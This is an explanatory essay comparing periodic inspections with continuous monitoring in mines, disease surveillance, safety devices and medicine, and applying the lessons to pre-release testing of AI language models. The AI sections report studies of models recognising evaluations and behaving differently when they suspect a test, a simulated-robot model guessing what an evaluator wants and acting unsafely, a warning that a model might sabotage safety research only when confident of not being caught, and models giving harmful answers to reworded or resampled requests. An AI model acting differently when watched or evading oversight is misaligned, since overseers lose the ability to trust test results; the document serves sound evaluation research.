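The researchers followed injuries for several years after the inspection. Tidying up for an afternoon would not have reduced injuries for that long, so at least some employers must have changed how they worked. The study does not show whether they did so because the inspector pointed out hazards they had not noticed or because they feared a fine next time. It also did not test what happens when employers know the inspection date in advance.

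This benefit also makes the results harder to generalise. If inspection cuts injuries by 9.4%, uninspected workplaces have about 10% more injuries than otherwise identical inspected ones. An estimate of an industry's risk based on firms' records after inspection would therefore be too low.

### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Car makers must show that a new model stays within limits on harmful exhaust gases. In the official American test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, while instruments measure the exhaust gases. Regulators fix the pattern so that every car faces the same test and a second laboratory can repeat it, but this also makes the pattern easy to recognise.

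*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars by researchers at West Virginia University for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The researchers measured nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, first in a laboratory and then with portable equipment while driving on ordinary roads. The legal limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

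Two of the cars were Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat. In the official laboratory test, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and the Passat 0.016, both well within the legal limit. On the road, the Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35, depending on the route, and the Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Hills, traffic and cold engines raise any car's emissions above its laboratory result, but the third car, a BMW, stayed near or below the limit on most of the same routes, so ordinary driving could not explain a gap that large.

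The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained the cause in a notice of violation in September 2015. Software in the Volkswagen cars checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls fully. At other times it reduced them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the permitted level. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said about 11 million worldwide had the software.

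According to the EPA, Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014 to fix the problem, but California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted what the software did only when the regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

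The laboratory's instruments had been accurate, and 300 more runs on the rollers would all have been passes. Unannounced tests would not have helped either, because the software could detect a test without advance notice. Thompson and colleagues found the discrepancy by measuring the same quantity on the road, where the software did not recognize a test. The European Union began to require road tests of this kind for new models in 2017. A road test is less repeatable than a laboratory test, but it is much harder for a car's software to distinguish from ordinary driving.

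### How well AI models recognise a test

In the third case, no engineer decided that the system should recognise tests. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Developers then test the model by, for example, sending it harmful requests to see whether it refuses, or putting it in a staged situation where it could deceive somebody. These tests often look artificial, and a model can learn from its training what artificial situations look like.

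Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it then behaves differently. A model may write that it suspects a test, usually in the reasoning that many models produce before their answer. It may also answer differently than it would in real use. Only this change in the answer makes a clean test result misleading, but it is the hardest to detect, because measuring it requires knowing how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

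To measure recognition, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and chats that users had shared. A model read each transcript and answered up to five yes-or-no or either-or questions about it, such as whether somebody was likely to use the output or to score it. Each transcript's score was the share of "test" answers, from 0 to 1.

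The usual summary of such scores, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The twelve models that Li and colleagues examined scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6, made by the AI company Anthropic, scored highest. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest score, which suggests that the problem is growing.

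Measuring this fairly was difficult. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, so the researchers chose the best set for each. Using one fixed set would have understated some models' scores by up to 0.08. Which model wrote the transcript also accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 looked more like real use to every judge. A study that mixed transcripts carelessly could therefore rank the models in the wrong order.

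The scores come from asking the model directly whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test. The real conversations they used came from public sources and may differ from what a company's own users send.

Open models, which anybody can download and run, do less well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on 500 chat transcripts and found that 24 did better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions mattered more than size, adding between 0.05 and 0.17, whereas a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

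Some of this apparent skill was a reaction to layout. Tests often have a standard format, such as multiple choice, so a model can score well by noticing it. Nayan and colleagues checked this with 5,733 prompts that separated format from purpose, including tests written casually and real requests laid out like a benchmark. The best model's score fell to 0.622, and two models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 dropped to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing. For those two, a tester could remove most of the clues by changing the layout. The study did not include the best commercial models, which may rely on subtler clues.

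### Recognition inside the model

A third study looked inside the models instead of asking them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used six open models, whose internal activity researchers can record as long lists of numbers. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took from an earlier study 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator.
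2. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal numbers for one version from those for the other. The average of these differences gave a direction that separates "real use" from "test".
3. They scored new prompts by how far their internal numbers lay along this direction. Half of the new prompts came from real conversations and half from a published test of honesty.

In all six models, the scores separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best processing layer in each. Picking the best layer somewhat inflates the result, and the two sets of prompts also differed in topic and length. But random directions did not separate the two sets in the same way, and the 16 pairs matched in style and subject.

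Heidari and colleagues then checked whether the models wrote anything about being tested. They took 1,000 prompts from the honesty test, collected three answers to each, and had another AI model grade the answers for signs of test awareness. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers showed none. The prompts with the most test-like internal scores were hardly more likely than the others to draw such remarks. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in most models it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction.

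Pushing the internal numbers towards the "test" side made some models write about tests more often, so these numbers can affect what a model writes. But a tester who finds no mention of a test in a model's output has learned very little about whether the model distinguishes tests from real use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same gap in a leading commercial model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the report it published with the model, includes the institute's comparison with two earlier models:

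| Model | Mentions being evaluated | Picks the evaluation out of two conversations | Identifies a single evaluation as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

Of the three models, the newest mentioned tests least often but recognised them best. Someone who tracked only the first column would have concluded that the problem was going away. The last column is harder to interpret without knowing how often each model also mistook real conversations for tests. In the middle column, however, guessing would give 50%, and Opus 4.6 scored well above that.

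### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

When a model writes that it may be in a test, the remark itself often seems to have little effect on its behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) report a similar result in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the internal activity that accompanied such remarks in one open model. The remarks nearly disappeared and the model refused fewer harmful requests, but the loss of the remarks explained no more than a tenth of the fall in refusals. Answers that would not have contained such a remark also changed, so much of the suppressed activity apparently contributes to refusal directly.

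*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports on 500 runs of the open model Qwen3-32B on each of 55 harmful requests. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it suggested that the user was testing the model's abilities, and 79.8% when it suggested a test of the model's safety. These large differences do not show that the suspicion caused the refusals. A request that looks unusually dangerous may both prompt the thought of a safety test and make refusal more likely. When each request was given equal weight, the gap between the no-test and safety-test refusal rates shrank from 45 percentage points to 35. Zhuang and Aranguri had also chosen the 55 requests because they drew the most remarks about testing.

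*SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, shows that a model's mention of a possible test can reveal little about what it will do next. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Yet a model can recognise a test without knowing what the testers want. In one episode, a model noted in its reasoning that this was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the right answer, then guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

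Models can also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a forum post by an independent researcher, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests when its instructions included a statement that safety researchers were about to review its response. A large Qwen model became 22 points more likely to refuse. In the runs behind this comparison, neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. This is one person's work and needs repeating, but the opposite effects are a reason not to assume that models always behave better when they detect a test.

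Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 open models, varying the introduction. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, but with only 13.2% when the introduction said a grader would assess the response and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. The introductions made almost no difference for harmless requests, which the researchers included as a control. If the models had simply been behaving better under test, saying the situation was real should have increased compliance. Perhaps both introductions made the harmful requests seem more serious.

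Of fifteen possible correlations among measures of recognition, behaviour and response to internal adjustment, only one was statistically significant across the models. It was between how well a model detected tests and how it responded to changes of framing. A model's AUROC for detecting tests therefore cannot be used to measure how misleading its test results are.

### Clean results from a model that may recognise the test

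Tests still have some value if a model recognizes only some of them as tests. Suppose a model behaves badly only in situations it treats as real, and it treats one test in five as real. If 300 tests find no problem, only about 60 of them could have revealed it, so by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on how often the hazard appears in real use is about 5% instead of 1%.

This calculation assumes that the mistakes fall at random across the tests. The model might mistake all the simple tests for real use and recognise all the elaborate ones, so that the tests of the most serious behaviour reveal nothing. It might also behave badly only when it is almost certain that a situation is real, and very few tests would be convincing enough to reveal this. The AI Security Institute raises this possibility in its account of Opus 4.6. It found no case of the model sabotaging safety research, but warned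 that the model might do so extremely rarely, or only when confident of not being caught.

Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests AI models for deception, responded more drastically to the same problem. It received early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no serious misconduct, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo judged that learning much more would require substantial further experiments and a long time, and it declined to give a formal assessment. In their published joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic state that the tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's safety.

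Apollo treated the clean result more carefully than most inspectors do, but only because of the model's remarks about being tested. In the institute's own tests, Opus 4.6 made such remarks in only 2.3% of interactions, although it could tell most of those tests from real use when asked. If Apollo had seen as few remarks, it might have issued an assessment on evidence that was no better.

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, as OpenAI attempts with its simulated deployments. Another is to check whether the tests that are easiest to recognise give different results from the others. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, using questions meant to detect whether retraining has made a model's behaviour worse. He calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". The questions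 that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others, which is mildly reassuring for the two small models he used. But all his questions looked like tests to some degree, so the comparison cannot show how the models would have answered questions that didn't.

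## Looking at intervals and looking all the time

Visiting inspectors have to guess when a hazard will appear, and staff can tidy up just before a visit. An instrument that runs day and night avoids both problems. But it can break without anyone noticing, and a year without an alarm may mean only that the dangerous conditions never occurred.

### Catching an episode that passes

Suppose gas fills part of a mine for d hours and then clears. An examiner takes one instantaneous reading there every T hours, and the episode is equally likely to start at any moment between two readings. If d is shorter than T, the examiner catches the episode only if it starts in the d hours before a reading, which has probability d/T. If d is T or longer, at least one reading must fall within the episode.

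A quarterly reading has a 6/2,190 chance, or about one in 365, of detecting a six-hour episode. A reading once every eight-hour shift has a 75% chance, and readings every minute will always detect it. These figures assume that the instrument always detects gas that is present. If it detects gas only half the time, the first two chances halve. An instrument that reads every minute takes 360 readings during the episode, so it will still almost certainly detect the gas unless something makes every reading miss it.

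A reading can also detect the gas too late. If the miners have to leave within half an hour of the gas appearing, a reading has to fall within that half hour, and the chance that one does is 0.5/T.

| Time between readings | Chance of catching a six-hour episode | Chance of catching it in the first half hour |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a year | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| A week | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| A day | 25% | 2.1% |
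| An eight-hour shift | 75% | 6.3% |
| An hour | 100% | 50% |
| A minute | 100% | 100% |

Even when the once-a-shift reading catches an episode, half the time the gas has already been there for more than three hours.

Finding out that a mine has a gas problem is much easier than catching every episode. If a mine has ten six-hour episodes a year, an examiner who takes a reading every shift will catch seven or eight of them on average, and the chance that he misses all ten is about one in a million. He will soon know that the mine is gassy, although he cannot protect the miners from every episode. With four readings a year, he has a 97% chance of missing all ten and may never learn that there is a problem.

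The formula fails if the gas is released on a regular schedule. If the examiner takes readings at 8 a.m., 4 p.m. and midnight, and blasting releases gas from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. each day, he will miss every episode, although d/T is still 75%. Varying the times of the readings would solve this.

### Gas behind mine seals

American coal mines often close off worked-out areas with thick walls called seals. In January 2006, methane exploded in a recently sealed area of the Sago Mine in West Virginia and killed twelve miners. Few researchers had measured the air behind seals before then. The industry had assumed that this air soon became inert, meaning that it could not burn, and stayed inert, according to *Progress toward improved engineering of seals and sealed areas of coal mines* (Zipf, Brune and Thimons, 2009).

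The first large data set came from thousands of gas samples taken behind seals at a few mines. More than 99% of the samples were inert, yet Zipf and colleagues count twelve documented explosions in sealed areas between 1986 and 2006.

These figures do not contradict each other. If the air in every sealed area were explosive 1% of the time, 99% of random samples would be inert, but each area would be dangerous for about 88 hours a year. The samples would look the same if one area in a hundred were always explosive and the rest never were. Telling these cases apart requires monitoring the same area over time. Methane can build up through the explosive range after miners seal an area, and air that has become inert can become explosive again if rising atmospheric pressure pushes oxygen in.

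After Sago, the US government required stronger seals. Many operators chose a design strong enough that the rules required only periodic gas samples. Schatzel, Krog and colleagues (2015), in *A study of leakage rates through mine seals in underground coal mines*, point out that changes in the gas behind seals were "poorly defined" because sampling was infrequent and mines reported few data. They installed instruments along a row of seven seals at a mine in Montana and recorded more than 30,000 sets of readings, one every five minutes from the start of February to the middle of May.

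The total leakage through the seven seals varied from zero to 0.036 cubic metres a second, roughly in proportion to the pressure difference across them. It lagged changes in atmospheric pressure by about eight hours in February and March, and about ten in April and May. Weekly samples could not have revealed this lag. The lag matters to an inspector who uses the barometer to choose when to visit, because he could arrive on the right day but before the leakage has responded. It probably differs from mine to mine.

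A barometer would have been a poor substitute for instruments at the seals. In a statistical model by Schatzel and colleagues, atmospheric pressure explained only 45% of the variation in the pressure difference across the seals. The model did not account for changes the operator made to the ventilation during the study.

The coal at this mine gave off carbon dioxide rather than methane, so the study shows how gas leaks through seals but not how often the air behind them is explosive. The study also covered only one mine, for less than four months.

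### How a clean result ages

Between inspections, a clean result gradually becomes weaker evidence. Vets have a method for calculating how quickly, because countries that want to trade in animals often have to show that they are free of a disease that nobody has found there for years. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, set out the method, which works as follows:

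1. Choose a starting probability that the country is infected, called I here. Many studies use 50%.
2. Estimate the probability S that a year's testing would find the disease if it were there. This depends on how widespread the disease would be, so the vets have to assume a minimum level, known as the design prevalence.
3. If every test that year is clean, use Bayes' theorem to update the probability that the country is free of the disease. It becomes (1 − I)/(1 − I × S). With I at 50% and S at 90%, this is about 91%.
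4. Before the next year's tests, multiply the result by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the disease has arrived in the meantime. Then repeat from the second step.

The fourth step lowers the value of a result as it ages. An inspector can apply it to a mine or a chemical plant, where p is the chance that a change has made the hazard possible. Suppose an inspection leaves him 99% confident that a hazard is absent, and the hazard has a 2% chance of arising each month. Without another inspection, his confidence falls to 0.99 × 0.98¹², or about 78%, after a year and to about 48% after three years.

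A steady rate of 2% a month makes sense only when nobody knows when the change will come. If a miner breaks into an old tunnel on Friday, Monday's clean inspection result immediately loses most of its value.

Further clean tests restore some confidence, but only up to a limit. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of how well Australia would detect polio, shows that as clean results accumulate, the probability that the disease is present just before each round of tests settles at p/S if p is smaller than S. If S is smaller than p, the hazard arises faster than the tests can rule it out, and confidence keeps falling.

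The table below applies this to the hazard with a 2% monthly chance of arising, after a long series of clean tests.

| Test | Confidence just before a test | Confidence just after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, finds the hazard 90% of the time | 76% | 97% |
| Monthly, finds it 90% of the time | 98% | 99.8% |
| Monthly, finds it 50% of the time | 96% | 98% |
| Monthly, finds it 10% of the time | 80% | 82% |

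A mediocre monthly test gives better assurance over the year than a good annual one if the monthly tests are independent and can take place under the operating conditions in which the hazard appears.

Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, consider p, the chance of introduction, almost impossible to estimate from data because there are too few comparable cases of a disease arriving. Researchers therefore often try several values, and the choice can determine the conclusion. For example, *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* estimates the probability that koalas on an Australian island were free of a chlamydia bacterium after 22 years of surveillance. The probability was 96.5% if the yearly chance of introduction was 1%,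 but only 38.9% if it was 20%. Both figures assume that at least 1% of the koalas would carry the bacterium if it were present.

*Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a study of a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, began with yearly chances of introduction of 1% and 5%, or an average of one introduction every hundred or every twenty years. It also reports that the disease reappeared in Georgia in March 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak.

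### Two countries that had found nothing

The choice of design prevalence can matter as much as p. Sweden had never found the fox tapeworm, a parasite that can cause fatal disease in people, and wanted to keep strict import rules for pets. In *Combining information from surveys of several species*, Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011) combined ten years of negative tests on foxes, raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boar and rodents, and concluded with 99% probability that Sweden was free of the parasite in December 2009.

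That figure assumed that at least 1% of foxes would carry the parasite if it were in the country. When the researchers lowered this to 0.05%, the probability fell to 54%. In February 2011, Sweden found the parasite for the first time. A survey of 2,985 foxes then found that about 0.1% carried it, according to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*. The parasite may have arrived after 2009, or been there for years at a level too low for the surveys to detect, a possibility Wahlström and colleagues had raised.

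The second possibility is less likely than it sounds if the infection level had always been 0.1%. Swedish laboratories had tested nearly 3,000 foxes over the decade, mostly with a method that detects about 84% of infections, and at that level the chance that every fox would test negative is about 8%. But the parasite could have been rarer in the early years. The 99% figure was a reasonable answer to whether at least 1% of foxes were infected, but concluding from it that Sweden had no tapeworm was a much stronger claim.

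Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, checked the method against two periods in which Nigeria had found no wild polio. Health workers there look for polio by testing children with sudden paralysis and by testing sewage. Both methods miss most infections. Testing paralysed children finds roughly one infection in 230, because only about one in 200 causes paralysis and some of those cases go unreported or yield poor samples. Sewage testing covered few people in 2014 to 2016, when on average only about 3% of a district's population lived near a sampling site.

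For that period, the researchers estimated that a month of surveillance had a 5% to 9% chance of finding the virus if it was still circulating at the design prevalence, so one clean month, with no virus found, was very weak evidence that it was gone. But the virus was unlikely to come back from abroad (they assumed a chance of about one in 1,000 each month), so the evidence from earlier clean months kept most of its value. After 23 clean months, the estimated probability that Nigeria was free of the virus had risen from 50% to 85%. In July 2016, the virus was found in Borno state, and its genes suggested that it had been circulating unnoticed. The next run of clean months lasted until the authorities certified Nigeria free of wild polio in August 2020, by which time the estimate was 98%.

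Nightingale and colleagues take both outcomes as support for the method, but two outcomes are a weak test of probabilities. An estimate of 60% in 2016 would also have been consistent with what happened. The result depended, too, on the design prevalence of one in 100,000. With one in 10,000, the model would by the middle of 2015 have given a high probability that the virus was absent, when it was still spreading.

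Borno had another problem that is hard to capture in such a model. Conflict had made parts of the state inaccessible, but official measures of surveillance quality remained well above their targets in the vast majority of districts. Estimating S from those measures can therefore create too much confidence about areas without surveillance.

### Testing devices that are normally idle

A proof test shows that a safety device that rarely has to act works when it is tested. The device may fail the next day, and nobody will know until the next test or emergency. Engineers calculate the average share of time it is out of action, which they call its average unavailability.

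Suppose the device fails at a constant rate of λ a year, and staff test it every T years and repair any fault at once. Just after a test, the chance that it has failed is zero. At a time t later, it is about λt, so just before the next test it has risen to λT. Because it rises in a straight line, its average is half the final value:

average unavailability = λT/2

If a gas alarm develops a hidden fault once in 20 years on average, λ is 0.05 per year. The alarm is out of action 2.5% of the time on average if it is tested once a year, and about 0.2% if it is tested once a month. If dangerous gas appears once in ten years, a mine that tests annually will have gas and no working alarm about once in 400 years.

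HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the same formula, but only for devices that have to act no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as staff test them. If a device has to act every week but staff test it only once a year, the first emergency after it fails will usually come before the next test, so testing does little to reduce the number of failures in emergencies.

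Shortening the interval helps only up to a point. Suppose the alarm is switched off for an hour during each test while the mine keeps working. Daily testing would leave the miners without an alarm for 4.2% of the time, which is worse than testing once a year. The best interval in this example is about 25 days, at which the time lost to hidden faults equals the time lost to testing. The alarm is out of action for about 0.34% of the time at that interval. Staff can also leave a device disconnected after a test, which is another reason not to test it more often than necessary.

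Many modern devices test themselves continuously. Liu and Rausand distinguish dangerous failures that this self-testing finds almost immediately from those that stay hidden until a proof test. If self-testing finds 90% of the alarm's dangerous faults, the rate of hidden ones falls from 0.05 to 0.005 a year, and average unavailability with an annual proof test falls from 2.5% to 0.25%. The faults that self-testing finds add only about 0.004% if each takes eight hours to repair. Without self-testing, staff would have to do a proof test about every five weeks to achieve the same result.

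A gas alarm's self-test can find a broken wire or a failed power supply but often misses a blocked air inlet, so someone still has to check the alarm with test gas.

A continuous monitor needs these tests too, because one that has not sounded for a year may be working in clean air or may have failed. Some designs send a regular signal to a control room, so that an alarm sounds if the monitor fails.

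### What a monitor can claim

A good monitor supports the claim that if the hazard appears at the sensor, people will know soon enough to prevent harm. Checking that claim requires comparing how fast the hazard grows with how long it takes to measure it, sound the alarm and respond.

Suppose an alarm sounds when methane reaches 1%, and the gas becomes explosive at 5%. If the concentration rises by a tenth of a percentage point a minute, it takes 40 minutes to go from 1% to 5%. A sensor that responds within a minute leaves enough time for workers who need 25 minutes to get out. If the concentration rises ten times as fast, they have only four minutes, and the sensor's warning comes too late for them to escape. An automatic switch can still cut the power in time, but a spark might come from something other than the electrical equipment.

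The monitor cannot show that the hazard is absent under conditions that have not yet occurred. A sensor that takes a reading every minute collects 525,600 readings a year, but if atmospheric pressure fell sharply only twelve times, the readings provide only twelve tests for gas that appears during such falls. If all twelve tests found no gas, the 95% upper bound on the chance of gas during the next fall is about 22%. If none of the falls exceeded 3,000 pascals, the readings give no direct evidence about a fall of 5,000 pascals.

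Schatzel and colleagues suggest that a mine could use its monitoring record to predict leakage for pressure changes larger than any yet recorded. This may be reasonable for their seals, because leakage rose almost linearly with pressure. But the model's prediction fails if a seal cracks under the greater pressure.

The monitor will still be running when pressure falls by 5,000 pascals, whereas an inspector who comes four times a year will almost certainly not be there. The monitor's clean record may be nearly as uninformative about that day as the inspector's, but the miners are much safer with the monitor, provided it works and they respond to it.

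### How monitors fail

A monitor may be in the wrong place. Methane is lighter than air and can collect in a layer under the roof, so a sensor near the floor may read zero while men work beneath explosive gas. In sealed areas, a typical system samples the gas at one point about five metres behind each set of seals. The area beyond can extend for kilometres, and Zipf and colleagues list how evenly the gas mixes there as an unanswered question.

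A monitor can also measure the wrong thing. A methane alarm would not have sounded at the Montana mine, where the gas behind the seals was carbon dioxide, which can suffocate people. It would not detect coal dust either. Adding sensors for other hazards helps only if someone has thought of those hazards.

Some monitors are slower than the word "continuous" suggests. Zipf and colleagues call the tube systems that most Australian coal mines use to bring air to an analyser continuous, but the analyser samples the tubes in turn and usually returns to each point only every one to three hours. If a release of gas lasts half an hour and the analyser returns every three hours, the chance of catching it is about 17%, by the d/T formula. The gap between samples matters less in a sealed area, where the gas may take days to become explosive, than beside a machine cutting coal.

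Someone may disable a sensor deliberately, as when the superintendent at Upper Big Branch had a methane monitor rewired. More often, readings are lost for ordinary reasons. In the Montana study, power cuts caused the loss of 14 of the hourly readings needed for the analysis, and the researchers filled the gaps with estimates. Those gaps hardly matter in a study of average behaviour, but an alarm might have been needed in those hours. A storm that lowers the air pressure can also bring down a power line, so the monitor may be most likely to fail when gas is most likely to escape. The study's carbon dioxide sensor was also so coarse that its readings moved in steps, and the researchers had to leave leakage out of part of their analysis.

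The last kind of failure is the false alarm. Suppose dangerous gas is present in one shift out of 1,000. The monitor sounds in 99% of those shifts, but also in 1% of the shifts without gas. Over 100,000 shifts, the results would be:

| | Gas present | No gas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real, although the monitor is right 99% of the time. False alarms outnumber real ones because far more shifts have no gas. Silence is much more reliable, since gas is present in only about one silent shift in 99,000. The same is true of any monitor for something rare, including monitors for misconduct by AI systems.

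Taking readings more often can produce more false alarms. If each reading has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a false alarm, an inspector who takes four readings a year will hardly ever see one, while a sensor that takes a reading every minute will produce about 53 a year.

False alarms become dangerous when people stop responding to alarms. If the miners come to ignore half the alarms, the monitor protects them in only about half of the shifts with gas, even though its detection probability is still 99%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real. Another solution is to sound the alarm only when two detectors both detect gas. If their errors are independent, about 91% of alarms are then real, although the system misses one more of every hundred shifts with gas. But if steam or dust sets off both detectors, the second adds little.

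An automatic response can tolerate more false alarms than people can. A switch that stops a machine works as well after the tenth false alarm as after the first, unless somebody tires of the interruptions and bypasses it.

### Heart monitors and strokes

Medical researchers have tested continuous monitoring in randomised trials, which are rare in other fields. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often comes and goes without symptoms. It lets blood pool in the heart and form clots, which can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Anti-clotting drugs lower this risk but can cause serious bleeding.

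Doctors usually look for atrial fibrillation with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that lasts about ten seconds. This is a point-in-time inspection of a condition that comes and goes. A small monitor under the skin can instead track the heart's rhythm for years.

The CRYSTAL AF trial, which Sanna and colleagues published in 2014, compared the two approaches in 441 patients who had had an unexplained stroke. About half received an implanted monitor, and the rest had ordinary follow-up. After six months, doctors had found atrial fibrillation in 8.9% of the patients with monitors and 1.4% of the others. After three years, the figures were 30% and 3%. Because the trial assigned patients at random, the difference must come almost entirely from how doctors looked for it. The trial was too small to show whether the monitors prevented further strokes.

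The LOOP trial, published by Svendsen and colleagues in 2021, was large enough to examine this. It recruited 6,004 people in Denmark aged 70 to 90 with no known atrial fibrillation but at least one other condition that raises the risk of stroke. A quarter of them received an implanted monitor, and doctors recommended anti-clotting drugs if it recorded an episode of six minutes or more. The trial followed participants for a little over five years.

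| | Implanted monitor | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started anti-clotting drugs | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke or a clot blocking another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |

The monitored group had an estimated 20% fewer strokes and clots, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from 39% fewer to 5% more, so the trial leaves open whether monitoring prevents strokes. Only about one person in six took the drugs because of the monitoring, so even a very effective drug could have changed the overall number of strokes only modestly.

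Another possible reason follows from the d/T model. A single brief ECG has a 50% chance of detecting atrial fibrillation in someone who has it half the time, but a chance of only about one in 730 in someone who has it for one hour a month. Occasional ECGs therefore mostly find people who have it much of the time, who probably have a higher risk of stroke. An implanted monitor finds the others too, but treatment may help them less. Doctors had learned how well the drugs worked mainly from patients whose atrial fibrillation had shown up on ordinary ECGs.

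Continuous monitoring is useful only if the problems it finds matter and the response does more good than harm. For example, a factory that replaces yearly inspections with continuous sensors may record hundreds of brief leaks that nobody knew about. If most are harmless, the number of leaks found will be a poor guide to the number of accidents prevented, and shutting down the plant for each one could create new risks.

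But the LOOP result does not show that methane monitors save few lives. An episode of atrial fibrillation raises the chance of a later stroke, and the drugs reduce that chance without removing it. An explosive mixture of gas can kill everyone nearby within seconds of a spark, so even a brief episode matters. People who leave in time are out of danger. Trials of methane monitors would need an enormous number of mines because explosions are rare. The case for the monitors depends mostly on knowing how gas explodes and on checking that the alarm, the power switch and the miners all respond fast enough.

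## Testing AI systems before release

Engineers can test a language model under many more conditions than they can a coal mine, because the model is a file of numbers that can be copied. They can run thousands of identical copies side by side, give each one a different conversation, and start again from the same state the next morning, since the file doesn't degrade between tests. Roughly equivalent testing for a mine would require copying it and running the copies through a thousand storms to see whether any exploded.

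Identical copies also have a drawback, because a fault in a language model is present in every copy, whereas a boiler may be sound even if the one next to it has a thin plate.

The company also has much less control over operating conditions than a mine manager does. Users decide what to ask, and they or their employers decide whether to connect the model to a search engine, a database or an email account. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a post from Singapore's AI safety institute, points out that people use complete systems that combine the model with document search, safety filters and tools. Tests of the model alone don't cover those combinations.

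A tester also cannot assume that similar inputs produce similar behaviour. A language model can refuse a question and then answer a paraphrase of it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, asking for much the same thing without using tricks to get an answer. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to the original wording in an estimated one in 8 million attempts. It gave a harmful answer to the worst rewording, which mostly swapped in synonyms, in an estimated 28% of attempts.

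Finally, a safety test typically has hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send language models billions a day. If 1,000 queries drawn at random from real use produce no failures, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to 3 million failures in a billion queries.

### The same request, 10,000 times

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. Angell and colleagues tested how much this matters using 313 harmful requests from a published set, none disguised to bypass the model's safety training. They collected one answer to each request with the model always picking the most likely next word, then 10,000 answers to each with the randomness turned on.

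| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one attempt | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
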